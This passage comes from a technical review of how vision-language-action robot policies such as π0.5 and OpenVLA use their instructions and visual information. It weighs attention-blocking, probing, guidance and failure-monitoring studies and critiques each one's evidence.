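The first stage uses CKA to compare activations between image and text tokens, and between the original vision-language model and later robot policies. Training mainly changed the text activations in π0.5 and the image and combined activations in OpenVLA. CKA does not show whether a particular variable can be decoded, so this stage does not test availability. Shi and colleagues also had no random baseline for CKA, and the prompts they used here differed from those the robots received when acting.

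In the second stage they blocked attention and ran the robots in closed loop, with 200 episodes per group of tasks. These are π0.5's success rates:

| Blocked route | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Text to action | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Image to action | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
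| Between image and text, and text to action | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

In π0.5, the instruction evidently reaches the action mostly through the image tokens. The policy can't do the Goal tasks without the instruction, yet it still succeeded at them 96.5% of the time when the action tokens had no direct access to the text tokens. When image and text tokens could not exchange information, success fell to 11.5%, about what policies score on these tasks without an instruction. Shi and colleagues conclude that a dominant route from image to action limits the role of language in π0.5, but these results suggest that a strong image route doesn't mean a weak role for language.

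On the Long tasks, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the text-to-action route as well raised it to 71.5%. Removing more information can't restore information, so the zero must largely reflect unfamiliar text activations that disrupt the action expert. On the same tasks, hiding the instruction's words from the action tokens lowered success by 7.5 points, whereas hiding only the start marker and line break around those words lowered it by 36.

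Blocking the text reduced OpenVLA's success to zero in every group. But the blocked text included the fixed question around the instruction, so the result does not show that the policy depends on the instruction's words.

The third stage covers parts of the image and edits the instruction. For π0.5, average success fell by 76.5 points when background colour replaced the target object, 45.9 when a black patch covered it and 29.2 when a mosaic did. A patch can still show where the object is, so the method of hiding something affects how important it seems.

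The results of the instruction edits are harder to interpret. Success fell from 75% to 30% when "frypan" replaced "moka pot", and rose from 75% to 100% when the instruction named a red mug instead of a white one. Shi and colleagues do not make clear whether success means completing the old task or the new one. A score of 100% could therefore mean that the policy always followed the new instruction or that it always ignored the change, which is why the protocol scores both tasks.

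The stages may not describe exactly the same policy either. With no intervention, π0.5 completed 93.5% of the Long tasks in the attention tests and 75.0% in the tests with covered images.

### Zhang's six conditions

Zhang (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?*, asks when it helps a robot to find out what has changed in its physical surroundings, such as the friction of a surface. Six conditions have to hold in order:

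- Reference: without adapting, the robot is competent enough to serve as a baseline.
- Identifiability: the available observations reveal the physical condition.
- Evidence use: the trained decoder lets those observations change its choice.
- Decision value: different conditions call for different actions.
- Selection value: choosing by condition beats applying one fixed adjustment everywhere.
- Safe realisation: the robot can carry out the chosen action within its declared limits.

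Identifiability resembles availability but concerns observations rather than activations. Evidence use corresponds to use, and the last three conditions divide effect into parts.

In two simulators, a system chose between two action strategies after acquiring one of four levels of evidence, from none to a full sensor trace. It chose correctly in all 2,304 decisions. Zhang then froze the system and tested it on data generated for three unfamiliar mechanisms, including stick-slip friction. It chose correctly in 81 of 96 decisions, or 84%.

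All 15 errors behind that average came from the 30 decisions where only the full trace held the answer, although the average alone looks like slightly imperfect generalisation. On those 30, the decoder gave the same answer every time, with the same confidence, and was right half the time. A simple rule that compared the lowest values in two traces got all 30 right, so the evidence seemed to be available but unused.

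The cause was the range of the inputs. Trace values reached 28,806 standard deviations from the training average, compared with at most 10.2 in training. The decoder compares each new input $x$ with stored training examples $x_i$, in the general form

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\, k(x_i, x),$$

where the similarity $k$ was zero for every stored example. Only the constant $b$ remained, whatever the trace contained. Within the training range, replacing a trace with one that called for the opposite answer changed the predicted probability by 0.915 on average. So the decoder did use the evidence when the evidence looked familiar.

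This case is the best argument for checking the range before testing use. It is small, though, with one decoder and one seed per mechanism, and Zhang ran the explanatory tests after seeing the errors. It shows that the confusion can happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

Other simulated tasks failed at other conditions. With a four-legged robot called Ant, brief probing raised the accuracy of picking the best strategy from 77% to 98%. But choosing by condition reduced normalised regret (the shortfall from the best choice) by only 0.00081 compared with the best fixed strategy. The accuracy gain came from a single condition, and the probing itself may have contributed little to it.

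With a two-legged walker, a selector given the right answers gained 0.0496, just short of the required 0.05. One fixed adjustment achieved three-quarters of that gain. Movement limits also cut off 19% to 22% of the adjustments' components, more than the 5% allowed, so the robot often did not carry out the action the system had chosen.

Zhang set most thresholds in advance, which prevents a researcher from changing them after seeing the results. A hard threshold can still give false precision. The walker's gain had an interval from 0.030 to 0.070, so the data can't show whether it is above or below the 0.05 threshold.

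The two designs complement each other. VLA-Trace locates routes inside a policy but has no range check or thresholds fixed in advance. Zhang has both but does not trace where in a large policy the information stops. Stopping after one failed condition, as Zhang does, saves effort when deciding whether to build something. When diagnosing a policy, it is better to run all three tests even if one fails, because contradictory results expose a faulty test.

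### What open-loop tests and rollouts cost

Open-loop interventions need little enough compute to run at every layer. Liao and Cao chose them for that reason, accepting that their evidence would cover pairs of frames rather than whole episodes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports more than 775,000 activation swaps, but only 3,000 simulated episodes and 100 physical trials per policy.

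The swaps located a narrow band of layers through which the action expert gets most of its information. In MolmoBot, replacing only what the expert receives from layer 24 moved the predicted path more than halfway to the reference. These tests used only the first moment of each episode, so the researchers also ran closed-loop tests. After equal further training, a version that kept only the connection to layer 24 averaged 44.5% success, while one that kept only the connection to layer 12 averaged 17.8%. The swaps therefore identified a connection that matters for whole tasks. Because both versions had further training, the comparison does not show how much the original policy relied on its other connections.

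The physical trials are much less precise. π0.5 succeeded in 64 of 100 trials with all its connections and in 67 with only three layers connected. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +16 percentage points, so a substantial loss or gain remains possible.

Open-loop results can also mislead when they average over a whole recording. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) compared 27 policy checkpoints in simulation. The average action error on demonstrations had a rank correlation of −0.61 with success, where −1 would be perfect. Restricting the error to critical moments such as grasping, and aligning the timing of the actions, improved this to −0.87. The plain average ranked five checkpoints trained on different amounts of data almost backwards (+0.90). The study measured errors rather than responses to an intervention, but the same reasoning applies because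 a 1 cm shift matters more at the moment of grasping than halfway across the table.

When resources are limited, it makes sense to search all layers in open loop on half of the scenes, then confirm the best one or two on the other half, because the best of many layers will look better than it is on the scenes used to choose it. Closed-loop runs can then concentrate on the confirmed layers. A precise closed-loop estimate takes many more runs. In the invented example, four times as many runs with the same success rate would narrow the interval from 5.5%–26.1% to 8.2%–18.5%. Simulated runs need fewer resources and can start from exactly the same state in both conditions, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

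## What each diagnosis means for repairing and monitoring a robot

A robot that fetches the tomato sauce when the instruction names the BBQ sauce could have one of several faults, and a repair for one of them may do nothing for the others:

| Finding | Repair to try first | Repair likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image is too blurred to tell the bottles apart | A sharper or closer camera | More training on the same images |
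| The image shows the difference, but decoders can't recover it after the image encoder | A better encoder, different pretraining or gentler fine-tuning | A new route to the action expert |
| The activations hold the right target, but the action doesn't depend on it | Data in which the target decides the action, or a new route to the action expert | A better camera |
| The action changes as it should, but the outcome doesn't | A better controller, or a benchmark that can register the change | More varied instructions |

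RelayWAM is an example of a new route. Most of the trials by Jiang and colleagues belong in the third row, because a probe could decode the new name but the arm rarely followed it.

A higher success rate after a repair doesn't show that the repair fixed the fault it was meant for. To show that a policy uses its instruction more, a researcher has to repeat the instruction swap and check that the arm follows the new instruction more often than it did before the repair.

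### Data in which the instruction decides the action

The most direct repair for an unused instruction is training data in which nothing else predicts the action. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate such data from existing recordings:

1. They cut each recording into short segments, each with a simple command such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. Where two segments meet, a vision-language model proposes something else the robot could have done there. It writes a new instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the simple command that fits it.
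3. A small policy that follows only simple commands generates the movement.
4. The new instruction and movement join the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

Their argument for this complements the ceiling in *LangForce* with a floor. If $c$ is the simple command, $\ell$ the instruction, $o$ the observation and $a$ the action, then

$$I(a; \ell \mid o) \ge H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid \ell, o).$$

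If each observation has only one continuation, the right side is zero. If each observation has four equally common continuations, and each instruction implies one of them, the right side is 2 bits, so the policy needs the instruction.

On 27 instructions in three environments, a navigation policy trained on the enlarged dataset outperformed one trained without it by 27%. That figure is presumably in percentage points, since Glossop and colleagues also say the success rate doubled. They report the same gain for picking and placing objects among distractors.

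These results measure success at instructed tasks, which is only indirect evidence that the policy uses its instructions. A robot that ignored its instructions could hardly carry out several different ones in the same place, so the improvement probably comes from greater use of them. But the enlarged dataset also contains more varied movements, which might improve success by themselves. Training another policy on the same movements with shuffled instructions would separate the two effects.

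### Guidance against a vision-only prior

Fang and colleagues try to strengthen the instruction without retraining the policy. Their method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes one action with the instruction and one from the images alone, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{guided}} = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{instructed}} - a_{\text{image}}).$$

Suppose that, given only the images, a policy plans to move the arm 10 cm to the left, to the tomato sauce. Adding an instruction that names the BBQ sauce shifts the planned endpoint to 6 cm left. Guidance with $\omega = 3$ triples that 4 cm shift, which puts the endpoint 2 cm to the right, on the side of the BBQ sauce. If the instruction did not change the action at all, no value of $\omega$ would help.

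The vision-only action can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a second policy trained without instructions. The second option worked better overall. These are its results on LIBERO-CF, averaged over the four groups of new instructions:

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the named task | Completes the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
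| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

The guided system makes more use of the instruction. The formula multiplies the difference between the actions for any two instructions by $\omega$, and the rise in contact with the named object shows that the change is in the right direction. But the guidance also disrupts the policies. π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 percentage points less often and the new one only 8.5 points more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 37.6 points less often and the new one 1.7 points more often.

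The fault is different when the instruction names a former background object. Guidance raised π0's contact with the named object from 70.9% to 85.2%, but its success only from 34.4% to 36.7%. With guidance, the choice of object is no longer the main problem, and better grasping would probably help more than further guidance.

Guidance also can't supply a missing skill. Without demonstrations of the new tasks, π0.5 failed all ten attempts at three of four tasks on a physical robot, with or without guidance. After two demonstrations of each task, it fetched the left-hand cup in four of ten attempts without guidance and eight of ten with it.

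A standard method from image generation trains one network to work with and without text by randomly deleting the text during training. This backfired with π0.5, reducing contact with former background objects from 39.3% to 9.5%. The deletions may have taught the policy to act without relying on the instruction.

### Keeping a policy steerable during fine-tuning

Another approach is to prevent the damage during training. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 or 100 demonstrations per task, then changed only the object or the location in the instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave such a policy repeating the trained task. Their method, DeLock, adds a penalty that keeps the image encoder's weights $\theta_v$ close to their values before fine-tuning:

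$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2.$$

At run time, DeLock also applies guidance at every denoising step, but it contrasts the new instruction with the trained one instead of with no instruction. Huang and colleagues tested seven changes of instruction in 20 trials each. These are the totals:

| Version | New object (3 tasks) | New location (3 tasks) | Door with a different label |
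|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and guidance | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 13 of 20 |
| Penalty only | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Guidance only | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

The robot repeats its old task whether the object or the location changes, so the two failures look the same from outside, but they respond to different repairs. For new objects, the penalty produces most of the improvement. Fine-tuning may have damaged the image features that link a name to an object, which would mean the failure is partly due to missing information. The team did not test this with probes, and the internal evidence is an attention map from one task.

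For new locations, the policy needs guidance as well. Guidance can only amplify a difference that the two instructions already produce, so the unguided policy must have used the words "left" and "right", despite the zero in the second row. Its response to the new word was too weak to take it to the other target, so the word had no effect on the outcome.

These tests show a change in content-specific use, because the robot carried out the new task when only the instruction changed. The method requires someone to specify the old instruction in advance, which would be harder for a policy with hundreds of tasks.

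Another option is to change the instructions and leave the policy as it is. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) reports that learning which instructions to give, from 10 successful runs, matched or beat fine-tuning the policy on 50. In unfamiliar scenes, fine-tuning made performance worse. A robot can therefore succeed more often without any change in how its policy responds to words.

### Changing the instruction in the middle of a task

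Amplification fails when there is almost nothing to amplify. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave π0 and π0.5 a new instruction after the robot had started moving (*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*). In a scene with two identical bowls, the policies followed all 80 changes made at the start of a run, but only 2 of 80 made 15 steps later, when the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps away from closing on a bowl.

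The transmission ratio measures the response by dividing the component of the action's change in the required direction by the size of the change required. In one example with π0.5, the ratio was 0.13, although the action tokens still gave the instruction 92% of the attention they had given it at the start. Attention weights were again a poor guide to how much the policy used the instruction.

Once the arm's motion identifies the task, the instruction is redundant. Any policy can be altered so that, in these states, it uses the instruction the state implies instead of the one it is given. The two instructions match in every demonstration, so the training loss stays the same, but the altered policy can't respond if the user changes their mind partway through the task. This proves that imitation permits this behaviour, not that it always produces it. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't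 remove the problem.

The experiments fit this account well. When the new instruction kept the object but changed its destination, π0.5 followed it in 48 of 48 trials up to step 40, while the arm's motion did not yet reveal the destination. The success rate fell sharply at step 80, once the robot was carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

Their repair, Wormhole, moves the arm to a state that suggests the new task:

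1. It samples 16 ways in which the policy might continue the old task.
2. It collects arm states from successful runs of the new task, before the grasp.
3. It matches the two sets with optimal transport, a method for pairing points at the lowest total cost. Here the cost is the expected time to complete the new task.
4. It moves the arm to the selected state at a limited speed and returns control to the policy.

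With Wormhole, success after a late change rose from 1.2% to 93.1% for π0.5 and from 0% to 93.1% for π0. Methods that amplify the instruction at run time reached at most 11.2%. Wormhole doesn't change the policy, so these gains don't show that the policy uses the instruction more. Wormhole relies on the policy's tendency to continue whatever task the arm seems to be doing. Returning the arm to its starting pose and restarting worked in 90.0% of trials for π0.5 and 83.8% for π0, so most of the benefit comes from moving the arm and relatively little from the choice of state. Wormhole's movements were much smoother, though.

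Li and colleagues also trained a version of π0.5 on data with instruction changes, and sent the instruction to the action through a dedicated token. This version followed 92.1% of late changes without Wormhole. The policy itself now responds where it previously did not, which is evidence that it makes greater use of the instruction. It also did significantly better than ordinary imitation on the same data, which suggests that both the new route and the data helped.

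### Using information that the policy neglects

Information that a policy doesn't use can still be valuable to another program. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, trained a small neural network to read the positions of objects from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. They then compared its estimates with the gripper's position when it first closed, in 300 simulated runs with altered object layouts. These are the average distances from the target object:

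| Runs | Decoded position | Gripper when it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In the failed runs, the position decoded from the activations was much closer to the object than the arm was. (The paper's text gives the decoding error as 12.4 cm instead of 10.4, which doesn't change the comparison.) The team's conclusion that the fault lies exclusively in the step from activations to action is too strong, because the decoding error also tripled in failed runs, and 10 cm is enough to miss a bottle. The decoder is also a nonlinear network trained on 50,000 examples, so it may compute positions that the policy itself never computes.

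ProbeAct uses the decoded positions to detect failures. For example, if the gripper rises and the object stays where it was, the grasp has failed. After one failure, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure in the same place $c$, it sets up a zone of radius $r$ around that place. It then makes the smallest change to the commanded movement $u$ that satisfies

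$$\nabla h(x)^{\top} u \ge -\gamma\, h(x), \qquad h(x) = \lVert x - c \rVert^2 - r^2,$$

where $x$ is the gripper's position and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it may approach the zone.

Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 69.6% to 74.1%, but the policy's own use of object positions stayed the same. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 40.3%, was on tasks where the arm started in a different pose. The correction keeps the arm away from the place where it failed but doesn't steer it towards the decoded position, so some of the gain may come from trying again elsewhere.

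On the Goal tasks, the policy with ProbeAct completed 151 of the 875 runs that it had failed alone. The published counts don't account for another 73 of the 2,591 runs. The policy presumably completed these alone but failed them with ProbeAct, which would cancel about half of the benefit.

### Decoding eventual success

Zhang, Nie and colleagues used linear probes to predict whether a run would succeed and how soon (*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, 2026). The target was $0.99^{n}$ when a successful run had $n$ steps left, and zero throughout a failed run. To rule out simple shortcuts, they compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step. Probes on π0.5 ranked about 92% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for a control with shuffled labels.

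On tasks that the probe had not seen, the best π0.5 features gave an $R^2$ of 0.55. CLIP and DINOv2, two general image encoders that are not robot policies, both reached 0.51, and random projections reached 0.39. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore visible in the scene, such as whether the plate has moved, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the policy estimates its own chance of success.

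The probe's score also barely reflects which task the robot is supposed to do. When the researchers swapped the instruction and kept the image, one π0.5 probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs. A monitor based on such a probe could easily fail to flag a robot that was competently fetching the wrong bottle.

To test whether the score could improve behaviour, the team sampled 16 possible movements from π0.5, tried each in the simulator and used the score to help choose one. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate was 26.7% with normal decoding, 33.7% with a random choice among the samples and 44.3% with the score-based selector. On a drawer task there was almost no gain. The selector also used the simulator's reward and gave priority to movements that had already completed the task, so the comparison with random choice doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

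Such a probe can fail on new tasks. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, its $R^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.87 on new runs of familiar tasks, but between $-0.78$ and $-0.93$ on unfamiliar ones. A negative value means that always predicting the average would have been more accurate.

### Progress as an alarm

Progress Probes need only successful demonstrations. Bhardwaj and colleagues fit a linear probe to the share of the run that remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's estimate at step $t$ and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run, the alarm score is

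$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

A high score means the robot is behind schedule. In 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures, the score distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909. For individual moments, the AUROC was 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on a physical robot.

At a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 64% of failures, but only 19% by halfway through the run. If a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, the monitor would catch 32 of the failures and raise about 48 false alarms. That may be acceptable for calling an operator, but not for preventing damage early in a run.

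Part of the score depends only on elapsed time. If a probe always output 0.5, whatever the activations, and successful runs lasted 200 steps on average, the score would be 0.5 at step 200 and 1.0 at step 300. A timer alone would therefore detect some failures, but the study doesn't include one as a baseline. The activations clearly contribute something, since the same method reached an AUROC of only 0.61 with activations from another model, Robometer, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that experiment.

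The alarm also misses failures that don't slow the robot down. When the robot had to pour coffee beans without spilling any, the AUROC was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. When the probe had not trained on the evaluated tasks, the AUROC for this task was 0.84. With 20 runs per task, neither number is very reliable.

An alarm from any of these probes shows that an outside program can detect trouble, but not that the policy takes it into account. A probe also needs to be revalidated whenever the policy is trained further, because the activations may change even if the robot's behaviour looks the same.

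### Reliance on irrelevant parts of the image

A policy can also use information that it should ignore, such as a reflection on the wall. Zhang and colleagues, whose *Embodied Interpretability* appeared in May 2026, estimate this by blurring random sets of image patches and measuring how far the action moves. For patch $i$, their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) is

$$\mathrm{ISS}_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(1 - m_i^{(k)}\big)\, \lVert \hat a_k - a^{*} \rVert^2.$$

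Here $a^{*}$ is the normal action and $\hat a_k$ is the action under the $k$th random mask. The value $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if patch $i$ stays visible and 0 if it is blurred, and $p$ is the probability that a patch stays visible. Each image had 100 masks.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio, unlike a probe's accuracy, measures use. It is the share of the highest-scoring patches that lie in irrelevant regions. If the top group contains 20 patches and 7 show the wall or unrelated objects, the ratio is 0.35.

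They calculated the ratio for π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of which were in its training data, running 25 trials per task with each of five random seeds. The ratio's correlation with the success rate was $-0.77$, so tasks where the policy relied more on irrelevant regions tended to have lower success rates. This was the strongest correlation among the five sizes they tried for the top group.

The correlation between the ratio and success across all 41 tasks is promising, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on trained tasks and 24% on new ones, so the correlation partly reflects the gap between the two groups. The correlation among the new tasks alone would be more informative. All the data come from one policy, so they don't show that the ratio can identify the better of two policies. Unfamiliar tasks might also cause both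 low success and erratic responses to blurring, even if the background isn't why the policy fails.

If a high ratio does reflect harmful use, the natural repair is to train on data in which the background varies independently of the correct action. Repeating the measurement afterwards would show whether the dependence had fallen. The method takes about 5 seconds per moment, compared with 0.08 seconds for one normal action, so it suits testing before deployment better than live monitoring. It also needs a map of the irrelevant regions. A simulator provides an exact map, but a physical robot needs a segmentation model to produce one, and that model can make mistakes.

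### A person's hand in the robot's path

The difference between availability and use matters most when a mistake could hurt someone. Suppose a probe can use a policy's activations to locate a person's hand to within 2 cm. That is no evidence that the arm will avoid the hand. If hands never appeared in the arm's path in the demonstrations, a policy that swerves around a hand has the same training loss as one that continues straight.

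To test whether a robot arm avoids a person's hand, a researcher can run the policy in closed loop with a dummy hand, placing it in the arm's path in some runs and just beside the path in others while keeping everything else the same. The researcher records the smallest distance between the arm and the hand and the largest contact force. Editing the policy's internal representation to change only the hand's encoded position could then show whether the avoidance depends on that information or on something that accompanies it, such as a sleeve.

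A separate program could also read the hand's position from the policy's activations and stop the arm. This might add some protection, but the program would rely on the same cameras and image encoder as the policy. In *ProbeAct*, the decoded positions were least accurate in the runs where the policy failed, which is when a safety system has to work. A separate sensor would be less likely to fail at the same time as the policy.

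Even good results from such runs support only a limited claim. If the arm avoids the dummy in all 40 independent runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the collision rate still extends to 8.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,840 runs without a collision, and the result would apply only to hands, positions and lighting like those in the test.
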